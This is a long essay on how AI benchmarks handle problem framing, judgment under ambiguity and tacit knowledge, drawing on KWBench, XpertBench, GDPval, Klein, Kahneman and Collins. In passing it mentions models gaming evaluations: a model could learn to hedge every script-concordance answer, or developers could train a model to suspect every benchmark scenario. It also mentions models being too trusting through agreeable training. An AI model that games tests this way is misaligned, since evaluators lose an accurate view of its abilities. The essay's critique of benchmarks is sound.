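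Finding the relevant information can be very hard even when the request is clear. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives models multi-week projects whose source material is spread over thousands of files, including chat threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. A model that misses a decisive email will probably misjudge the problem too, so low scores on such tests could reflect poor searching, poor framing of the problem or both.

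### KWBench

*KWBench* (Maloo, April 2026) isolates problem framing by removing most of the searching. It presents 223 professional scenarios in which the obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis. Of these, 185 come from real incidents and 38 are adapted from other benchmarks, including GDPval. The model receives raw data and a request for a deliverable, with no indication of what kind of problem it faces. In one scenario, a vice president celebrates closing an $85,000 sale to a financial services company with 12,000 employees. The file lists six enthusiastic contacts at the customer but none from procurement, legal, security or finance, so the buying process has not actually started.

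Writing such files without giving away the answer takes some care. In early drafts, Maloo found a note calling contract terms "surprisingly loose", or the price of a deal already calculated as a multiple of earnings. The final versions contain only the terms and the raw figures, written so that no line stands out.

In the benchmark's acquisition scenario, a buyer offers to purchase a company, with a 48-hour deadline and a clause that would bar the seller from negotiating with anyone else for 60 days. Models tend to respond with a discounted cash flow analysis, which estimates the company's future cash flows, reduces them to their value today and compares the total with the offer. If, hypothetically, the analysis values the company at $40 million and the offer is $45 million, the offer looks generous and the model recommends accepting.

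The expert reasoning that Maloo recorded starts with the buyer. A rational buyer does not pay more than the company is worth to them, so an offer of $45 million means that this buyer values it at $45 million or more, perhaps at $60 million. The cash flow analysis does not capture this, because it values the company on its own and not in the buyer's hands. The deadline prevents the seller from learning what others would pay, and the exclusivity clause takes away the seller's bargaining power. On this reading, the seller's problem is how to discover the company's price on an open market, not whether $45 million exceeds $40 million. A response that never identifies the offer as a signal of the buyer's valuation scores zero, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

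It is a good reading, but others are possible. Buyers sometimes overpay, and a deadline may only mean that the buyer's loan offer is about to expire. A seller who is short of cash might be right to sign.

Each scenario has 15 criteria in three groups of five: mandatory, good-to-have and ideal. Missing any mandatory criterion reduces the score to zero. Otherwise the score is 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*, where *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria met. A response that meets every mandatory criterion, four of the good-to-have ones and three of the ideal ones gets 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.83. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately.

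Maloo ran 16 models three times each and kept each model's best run. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 61 of 219 scenarios (27.9%) by meeting all the mandatory criteria. GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. Both averaged about 83% on the scenarios they passed. On those it failed, Opus 4.6 still met roughly 60% of the good-to-have criteria, with competent, well-presented work on what the experts considered the wrong problem. The two models also often identified different problems, with both passing only 26 of the 82 scenarios that at least one of them passed.

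#### What the scores measure

Maloo argues that the models fail to apply knowledge they have. They can explain signalling or conflicts of interest when asked, yet accept a counterparty's claims uncritically in the scenarios. In one case, a sales executive who beats quota by 14% every quarter presents 50 pages of gloomy market analysis to justify a flat target, and no model questions this. Maloo suggests that training models to be helpful and agreeable may have made them too trusting.

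This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper reports no data on how well the models explain the concepts, and Maloo acknowledges that the decisive experiment is missing. That experiment would rerun the same scenarios with a hint, such as "consider what the other side wants". A sharp rise in scores would mean the models had been failing to recognise the problem, while scores that stayed low would mean they could not have handled it anyway. The 83% average cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers only scenarios the models passed, which may have been the easier ones. The formula also gives every pass at least 40%, which pushes the averages up and closer together.

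A model can also score zero after identifying the problem. In one scenario, a short seller, an investor who profits if a company's share price falls, has just published a damaging report about the company. Rebutting the report point by point is a trap, because the short seller has already prepared a reply. But the mandatory criteria also require the response to propose aggressive financial action, such as a share buyback, and to suggest a way of gaining time. A model that identified the trap but recommended a different defence would score zero, as would a model that recommended a point-by-point rebuttal.

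Only 85 of the 223 scenarios belong to the group about hidden strategic interests, while 105 fall under "domain execution", which includes financial analysis and research planning. Maloo reports pass rates of 0 to 39% for categories in the strategic group and 50 to 75% for those in domain execution, and treats this gap as the central finding. Those rates can't describe a typical model, since the eight best models averaged 17.8% overall. They appear to count a scenario as passed if any of the eight passed it. The gap is probably real, but no single model comes close to 75%.

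No people took the test either. Maloo, the paper's only author, works at the AI company Clio AI and selected the final criteria from drafts by three language models. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic and that the recorded reasoning resembled their own. The answers therefore represent particular experts' interpretations, and some are contentious. In one scenario, a company has six months of money left, and 42 of its 50 employees have signed a petition for a shared pay cut. A response scores nothing unless it chooses layoffs, on the grounds that a 40% pay cut would drive away the best staff. Without scores from other experienced managers, nobody knows whether a good human would get 90% or 40%.

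The results are also from early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Given how quickly scores on the Remote Labor Index rose, 27.9% is a poor estimate of how current models would perform.

Even if current models still had the weakness, it might not protect many jobs. An experienced banker who reads the acquisition file could tell the model to find out why the buyer is in a hurry, and let it do the rest of the analysis. That works as long as someone experienced reads the file. An owner selling a company for the first time would see a polished valuation with correct arithmetic and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

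### Recognising a problem and choosing one

KWBench is a partial counterexample to the claim that task benchmarks leave out problem finding. It has fixed inputs and a scoring method, and models fail it by working on the wrong problem. Recognising what kind of situation one faces is part of problem finding, and KWBench shows that a benchmark can test this, at least roughly. This test resembles the experiment in which physics students sorted problems by appearance and PhD students sorted them by principle.

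The test would be better if some of the scenarios were innocent. By design, all of them are misleading on the surface, so a model that suspected everyone would have an advantage. An adviser might review 100 offers, ten of which conceal something, and raise the alarm about all of them. A test made up of those ten would give the adviser full marks for suspicion, even though the other 90 clients got bad advice. Developers could train a model to behave this way once they knew what the benchmark rewarded. Adding ordinary offers, for which the straightforward analysis is correct, would show whether the model could tell which offers conceal something.

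This design does not test a larger part of problem finding, which is deciding what deserves attention. Maloo made sure that the scenario materials contain every fact a practitioner would need, and the reference files average 50 to 100 lines. Somebody has already decided that this offer, or this employee, deserves attention today, and has gathered the relevant papers. The model has to recognise a problem that the author planted in them, but it does not have to decide whether to spend the week on the offer, on the product that customers keep returning, or on something nobody in the company has noticed yet.

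A choice like that has no answer key. To know that the returned product was the better use of the week, someone would have to know how each alternative would have turned out, and people generally see the results of only the option they chose. A scientist choosing a research question faces the same difficulty, and the results are often years away.

The art-student study suggests a way to test such choices anyway. The researchers left the choice open, recorded how each student made it, and had experts judge the result without a list of required features. A similar test for AI might give a model access to a company's records for a month, ask it only to find something worth fixing, and have experienced managers compare its proposals with those of human consultants. This would be expensive, and if the managers agreed as little as the five art judges did, a reliable score would require many of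 them.

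## Judgment under ambiguity

Judgment under ambiguity means deciding what to do about a chosen problem when competent people may disagree. In KWBench's layoffs scenario, for example, some experienced managers would accept the pay cut instead. Managers might disagree because the evidence is unclear (nobody knows how many of the best people would leave), because the goal is unclear (the company could put its investors or its staff first), or because they have different standards for a good decision.

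Ambiguity differs from risk with known odds. A roulette player who bets on one number out of 37 doesn't know whether it will come up, but can quickly calculate whether the bet is worth making. Ambiguity also differs from difficulty. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers by hand is hard, but everyone who does it correctly gets the same answer. Deciding whether to tell a nervous patient about a very rare side effect takes a minute, and two good doctors may decide differently.

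### How fire commanders decide

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much to trust experts who make such decisions. Gary Klein studied experts at work and came to admire them, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions were often wrong. In 2009 they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* and found, to their surprise, that they agreed most of the time.

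Klein's view grew out of interviews with fire commanders, who direct crews and equipment at a fire. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about unusual or challenging incidents. Each commander first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went back over it, built a timeline and asked about the alternatives at each point. The interviews covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done at least two different things.

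The officers rarely felt that they had made a choice, although the researchers had expected to hear about difficult ones. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. They compared options at only 18 points (under 12%). Eight of those came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. At the other 11 points, the officers had to devise a new course of action. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

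Klein and his colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the type of fire and a typical response to it, then imagines carrying out that response in the building in front of him. If it seems to work, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it, and he thinks of another response only if he can't fix the first, so he never draws up a list of options and ranks them.

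Experience also helps commanders notice when a situation does not fit their expectations. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect.

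These interviews are evidence of how commanders remember making decisions, not of whether they chose correctly, which the researchers did not study. The researchers also had no formal check that two people would classify a decision the same way, and they sometimes had to suggest alternatives because the commander could not think of any. However, they looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and considered other explanations only when they found none, so their questions probably did not create the result.

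### Formulas and clinicians

Kahneman's scepticism had a different origin, in a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl looked at about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with the predictions of simple statistical formulas for outcomes such as success at university and violent behaviour. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

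A larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. Almost half the comparisons were ties, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. Even a tie favors using the formula, though, because it costs almost nothing to apply.

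Part of the explanation comes from a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then calculated how much weight they seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales, and turned the weights into a formula. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from.

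The formula contained nothing that the clinician did not already use, but it applied the same weights every time. A clinician might give one scale twice the weight of another on average, but sometimes three times the weight and sometimes the same, depending on the time of day or the previous patient. If these variations have nothing to do with the patient's condition, removing them removes errors. Kahneman and Klein regard this inconsistency as the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result.

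### When intuition deserves trust

Their joint answer is that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what is happening or what will happen next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers have largely agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

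An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less sure that he understood each new candidate.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A building usually gives physical signs before it collapses, and the commander soon learns whether it did. But a commander may still face a fire that earlier fires were poor preparation for. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its structural supports.

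Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. A trader gets quick and clear feedback every day but can learn very little from it, and some traders will mistake a run of luck for skill. An environment can still be regular when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets pay off over time.

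Several AI benchmarks test financial analysis, a field in which the same person's judgment can deserve trust on some questions and very little on others. Kahneman and Klein suggest that analysts may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. They call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking what customers owe a company but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. An analyst who forecasts next quarter's sales finds out within months if the forecast was right. One who judges whether a company will still be able to pay its debts in ten years has to wait a decade, and since most companies do not default, even a careless "yes" will usually turn out to be correct.

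The two conditions apply to judgments that later events can confirm or refute, so they help mainly when the evidence is unclear. They do not resolve disagreements about goals. For example, a manager who chooses layoffs may learn how many good people stayed, but that will not settle whether the company should have put its staff before its investors.

### How benchmarks handle disagreement

A benchmark score is of little use if it depends on who does the grading. When a task is ambiguous, designers can drop it, accept one expert's judgment, or average several opinions.

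XpertBench, from ByteDance, mostly takes the first approach. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) describes real expert work as ill-structured and full of ambiguity. But the team chose its 1,346 tasks, from fields including finance, law, education and medicine, by keeping only those with "clearly definable success criteria" and filtering out "subjective edge cases".

Most of the tasks have 15 to 40 checkpoints, and a response either satisfies each one or does not. Experts give each checkpoint a weight from 1 to 10, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied checkpoints divided by the total weight of all checkpoints. If a task had only three checkpoints, with weights of 10, 6 and 4, a response that satisfied the first and third would score 14/20, or 70%. This scoring method cannot record that a conclusion is defensible but contested.

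In one sample task, an analyst at a credit rating agency compares the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman over 2022 and 2023. The request specifies which ratios to calculate, including new orders divided by sales, and where to find the figures in the annual reports. This work is useful and a model could easily get it wrong, but members of a rating committee could agree on all the figures and still disagree about which company deserves the better rating.

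The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.2% on a subset of 245 tasks, although developers have since released stronger models. Another language model did the scoring, guided by an example that experts had marked. To check this scorer, Liu and colleagues subtracted the rate at which it disagreed with experts from the rate at which it agreed, and got 52%. If every comparison counted as either agreement or disagreement, the scorer agreed with experts in 76% of cases and disagreed in 24%.

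*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, relies more on one person's judgment. It contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. For each task, a single expert writes the request and the criteria and grades the responses of three models. Reviewers check every stage, and they judged that 41.4% of the criteria needed improvement. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 65.9%.

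When Wang and colleagues had two more experts re-mark 1,127 of the judgments, agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the experts were judging whether a response met a given criterion, and the check did not test whether they would have chosen the same criteria.

For example, one of the finance tasks asks whether a scheme that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets has succeeded, and whether it could be a model for other causes. Economists could argue at length about both questions. One criterion is that the response should state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. Almost anyone can check whether a memo includes that statement, but deciding whether a good memo needs it takes judgment, which the expert and the reviewers exercised when they settled the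 criteria.

GDPval leaves more room for disagreement, because its graders compare a model's whole deliverable with a human's and can consider style and relevance as well as accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues score the agreement between two graders as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0.5 if only one calls a tie, and 0 if they pick different winners. Human graders averaged 70.8% agreement with each other, and an automated grader that OpenAI built averaged 65.7% agreement with them.

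Graders who chose each winner by coin toss would average 50% agreement. People exceed that by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16, or three quarters as much, so the gap between the two figures is larger than it looks. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, so grading may become less reliable as models improve. The verdicts on individual tasks are also fairly unreliable. When other experts re-rated deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

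Low agreement can mean that graders are inconsistent, like Goldberg's clinicians, or that they have different but reasonable standards. Averaging more graders gives a better estimate if they are inconsistent, but it hides useful information if their standards differ. For example, a model might win half of its comparisons because every grader prefers its work on the same five tasks out of ten, or because graders split evenly on all ten. An employer could use the first result to decide which tasks to give the model, while the second suggests that the decision depends on the client. Showing each grader the same pair again a month later would help to distinguish inconsistency from differing standards, since a grader with a settled standard should usually give the same verdict twice.

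### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have tried to make test scores account for disagreement. *Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) explains a written test of how doctors and students interpret new information when a case is unclear. The name comes from "illness scripts", the organised knowledge that clinicians build up about how a disease usually presents.

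Each item begins with a short, deliberately incomplete case. In one example, a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after two weeks of intermittent vertigo and feels well between episodes. A question might then give a possible diagnosis, transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain), and a new fact, that she has a history of high blood pressure. The person taking the test chooses a number from −2 to +2 to show how far the fact weakens or strengthens the diagnosis.

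There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced clinicians takes the test first, and the credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Wan, Tor and Hudson, in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, illustrate the method with a panel of ten. If that panel had answered the question about the woman with vertigo, the credits would be:

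| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Calculation | 0/7 | 0/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 7/7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

A student who answers +1 gets 0.29, but would get nothing on an ordinary multiple-choice exam. Lubarsky and colleagues report that scores tend to rise with training, which is some evidence that the test measures a real skill. They acknowledge that it covers only one part of clinical reasoning. Because each question supplies the possible diagnosis and the new fact, the test does not measure whether someone would have thought of that diagnosis or looked for that fact.

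The scoring has a serious flaw. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed earlier results and found that people could raise their marks considerably by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most people who used the scale as intended. They conclude that this scoring method "cannot be recommended". The flaw would be worse in a benchmark for AI, because a model could easily learn to give a cautious answer every time.

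The test also rewards agreement with the panel rather than correctness. If the one expert who answered 0 is the best diagnostician on the panel, a student who reasons the same way gets 0.14. A panel of the clinicians in Meehl's studies would have rewarded students for repeating its mistakes. If five experts choose +2 and five choose −2, both answers get full credit although they contradict each other, and the score does not show whether the field is split or the question was badly written. In medicine, researchers could check the panel by following many similar patients and counting how many turned out to have the disease, but they would seldom have enough similar cases to check a panel's judgment of a disputed business strategy.

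### If the experts are poor judges

Some expert judgment is bad, so a benchmark that leaves it out may lose little. This is true of work such as stock picking, where there is hardly any skill to measure, and of decisions that formulas make better than people do. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers and made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. Poor human judgment also makes a job easier to automate, because software only has to match a low standard.

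However, the evidence against experts comes from cases that suit a formula. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs the right list of variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Records of which patients later became violent allowed Meehl to show that clinicians predicted violence badly. The tasks that benchmark designers reject as too subjective often have no reliable, measurable outcome, so Meehl's findings don't show that experts judge them badly, although they are a good reason not to assume that experts judge them well. A language model doesn't need a hand-picked list of variables, but testing whether its judgment is better than an expert's still requires a standard to check both against. Such a test is particularly hard in alignment research, where feedback on whether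 a model is really safe may be slow or absent.

Professionals still have to make the decisions that a benchmark leaves out. The rating committee, for example, has to issue a rating even if AI has written the whole analysis. If its members are poor judges, they may also be poor at supervising the AI. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

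Even a mediocre forecaster may be good at noticing unusual cases, which Kahneman and Klein count as a sign of real expertise. The officer in the burning house did not know where the fire was, and his first theory was wrong, but he saved his crew because he noticed that the fire was not behaving as it should. XpertBench is unlikely to include a comparable case from finance or law, because its designers chose typical, frequent tasks over unusual ones.

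## Tacit knowledge

The officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house acted on knowledge he could not put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and in 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't list the features that distinguish it from other faces.

Some unspoken knowledge would be easy to state. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists since the early 1970s, distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge in a 2010 book. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could state but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, think it obvious or don't realise it matters. For example, an accountant may know that one client's December invoices always arrive in February but never have written it down.

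In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans describe somatic tacit knowledge as the embodied knowledge that scientists need to build or handle their equipment. Dentists use the same kind of knowledge to feel, through an instrument, where soft decay ends and sound tooth begins.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. Collins locates it in society rather than in individuals, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of Collins's book. For example, a lawyer writing to the other side knows how blunt a letter can be before other lawyers in the city would think it rude. The limit shifts over the years, and lawyers keep up with it by working among other lawyers.

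### Copying a laser

Collins began by studying how laboratories learned to build a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their scientists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that none of them had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

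In a 2021 Q&A with *Physics Today*, Collins gave an example of what the written sources left out. Scientists working from a circuit diagram naturally put the laser's large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode and built theirs the same way.

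Written information could also be too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the electrode shapes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that conversation between the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

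Part of the problem was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you did something but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some British scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. Collins recalled in 2021 that the journals had contained very good information, but in his 1974 paper he described the early articles as little more than claims to have been first. Fuller articles might have made some of the visits unnecessary.

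But secrecy can't explain everything, because the developers did not fully understand the device themselves. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

### Measuring sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a similar case in more detail. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷.

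Q equals π times a vibration's frequency times the number of seconds the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 10⁸ means the vibration takes about 13 minutes to shrink that much, and a Q of 2 × 10⁷ means it takes less than three.

The method is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. But the crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp that holds the thread and the remaining air, and each of these losses makes Q look lower than it is.

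In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then tried 20 different suspensions in three weeks, using a piece of sapphire Checkhov had left them, and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a further week's work they measured a Q of more than 10⁸.

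Much of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov could have been written in a letter. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, so the thread was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and drain its energy. He spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, which left time for more attempts. He also used fine Chinese silk instead of the steel piano wire the group had used.

Grease was harder to explain. The Russians had published advice that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they had no way to specify the right amount. One Glasgow physicist judged it by looking at the band of grease the thread left behind. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin, so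 their notebook distinguishes "Fred-grease" from "George-grease".

The group's leader thought the most important lesson was patience. His group were tempted to accept a value if they got it several times in a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a result. Meeting him also convinced them that the Russian results were genuine, which kept them going through months of failure. Collins suggests that scientists could convey some of this in writing by publishing how many attempts a measurement took.

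Most of this knowledge was relational or somatic. Collins thought the two groups already shared a scientific language, so they did not need to pass on anything as deep as the unspoken rules of a language. Visits were not strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication, using tungsten wire, in July 1999.

Repeating someone else's study can also make scientists aware of their tacit knowledge. Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, observed replication work in psychology and found that it requires researchers to reflect on what counts as the same experiment and how much depends on skill and experience.

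### What surgeons leave out

Other researchers have tried to measure how much experts omit when they explain their work. They use cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews in which the interviewer takes an expert through a task and asks what they noticed and decided, and what else they could have done. Klein's interviews with fire commanders were an early example.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports on ten trauma surgeons who explained how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged section of artery. Four described the procedure from memory, and five used visual aids and surgical instruments. The remaining surgeon, chosen at random, was given a structured interview based on cognitive task analysis. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary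 decisions. The structured interview with one surgeon produced a more accurate and complete description than the unaided interviews with several.

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, generalize this into a rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The shunt study is too small to support such a rule. The figure also depends on which decisions the researchers counted as necessary. Their final protocol came from an interview with one surgeon, and one other surgeon approved it, so a surgeon who does the procedure differently might appear to have forgotten something.

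*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review, repeats the 70% figure and also cites an assessment in which structured prompting led surgeons to describe 22% more steps on average. If surgeons normally left out 70% of the steps and prompting recovered all of them, they would describe more than three times as many. Prompting may not recover everything, and decisions are probably easier to forget than actions, but the proportion of steps left out clearly varies a lot.

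The review attributes the omissions to experience that is mostly unconscious. In the shunt study, however, a surgeon could describe many of these decisions once an interviewer asked the right questions. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore relational. Recovering it seems worthwhile, because the review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had an effect size of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person trained this way would outperform about 81% of people trained by other methods.

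### Requests, files and rubrics

Experts write a benchmark task's request, choose its files and draft its rubric, so anything they cannot state is missing from all three. If a benchmark asked for instructions for measuring the Q of sapphire, and a Glasgow physicist wrote the rubric after Checkhov's last visit, the rubric might award points for a short suspension, silk thread and a film of fat. A model could get full marks, and a laboratory that followed the model's instructions could still use too much fat and measure a Q of 2 × 10⁷.

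Expert reviewers can easily miss such gaps, even on a benchmark like GDPval that excludes tasks involving extensive tacit knowledge. They check whether a colleague could do the task, but the colleague would know the same unstated things as the person who wrote it. A request that seems complete to every experienced nurse may omit something they all know. A model that doesn't know it will lose the comparison, so the benchmark does test a little tacit knowledge by accident, but readers can't tell from the score that this was the problem.

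Graders who compare whole deliverables can still apply standards they cannot put into words, whereas a rubric mostly prevents this. Designers could improve their rubrics by interviewing experts the way researchers interviewed the shunt surgeon. This would recover many unstated decisions, but probably not a physicist's sense of how much grease to use.

### Polanyi's paradox

The claim that AI cannot have tacit knowledge needs its own argument, and the best-known one goes by the name "Polanyi's paradox", which the economist David Autor coined in 2014. In its strongest form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

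1. To automate a task, a programmer must give a computer explicit rules for doing it.
2. A programmer can write those rules only if somebody can state them.
3. People do many tasks well without being able to state the rules they follow.
4. Programmers therefore cannot automate those tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument explains much of the history of computing. Software took over payroll, whose rules accountants can write down, long before it could reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

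Autor's own view was less absolute, because he discussed two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the environment until explicit rules are enough, as Amazon did with warehouse robots that carry whole shelves to human workers. They can also let a machine learn from examples. According to a 2015 commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, Autor accepted that both methods had made advances but doubted their long-term potential.

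Machine learning has since shown that the first premise is false. To build software that recognises faces, developers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a face, and usually nobody can extract one from the trained network. The third premise is still true, since people are no better at explaining how they recognise a friend, but this no longer prevents automation.

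Language is an even clearer case. In the sapphire paper, Collins gave the ability to speak acceptable phrases in one's native language as an example of knowledge that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models acquired this ability by learning to predict text. That is arguably a form of emulation, but it did not require a body, a childhood or a teacher who corrected mistakes.

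#### How far the reply reaches

Machine learning can acquire relational knowledge that leaves traces in the data. A model with access to several years of accounts could detect that one client's December invoices always arrive late, even if the accountant never mentioned it. The circuit diagrams did not show the position of the laser's capacitor, so training on more diagrams would not have helped. Photographs of working lasers might have helped, and a model that was good at electronics might have inferred that the lead had to be short.

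Somatic knowledge leaves few traces in text. A robot may be able to learn it from recordings of force and movement or from its own attempts. Engineers can also sometimes remove the need for it. Collins notes that a difficult experiment can become routine once someone packages it as ready-made equipment. For example, a machine that dispensed a measured amount of grease would not need a physicist to judge the amount by eye.

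Whether the reply also applies to collective knowledge is more contentious. According to Taber, Collins believes that this kind of knowledge lets people act on their interpretation of a social context in ways that machines cannot. Current language models are strong evidence that a machine can learn at least some of it, because communities reveal many of their unspoken standards in what they write. A model can probably tell that a lawyer's letter is too blunt, but it is likely to have more trouble with the standards of a group that writes little down, or with standards that have changed since its training. A colleague would quietly correct a new lawyer who did not know these standards, but a model gets such correction only if someone arranges it.

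Yet Yuan (2026) argues in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that similar actions can come from different reasoning, so a system trained on experts' actions may behave like them without interpreting a situation as they do. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental. A difference in interpretation could matter when conditions change, as it would for the gardener if the greenhouse controls failed. Otherwise, an employer may not care how a model reasons as long as its work is good.

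Some economists still treat tacit knowledge as a human advantage. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) divides American workers' tasks into 99,157 subtasks to estimate how much of each occupation AI can do. Language models then assessed, among other things, whether people retain an advantage on each subtask because it requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or "tacit expert judgment". These ratings are useful for comparing occupations, but they do not test whether AI has this expert judgment.

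### A trial with novices

Models have outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments, but much laboratory work is manual. Whether models also help with this work matters for security as well as science, because AI might help untrained people acquire skills they could misuse. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

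The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

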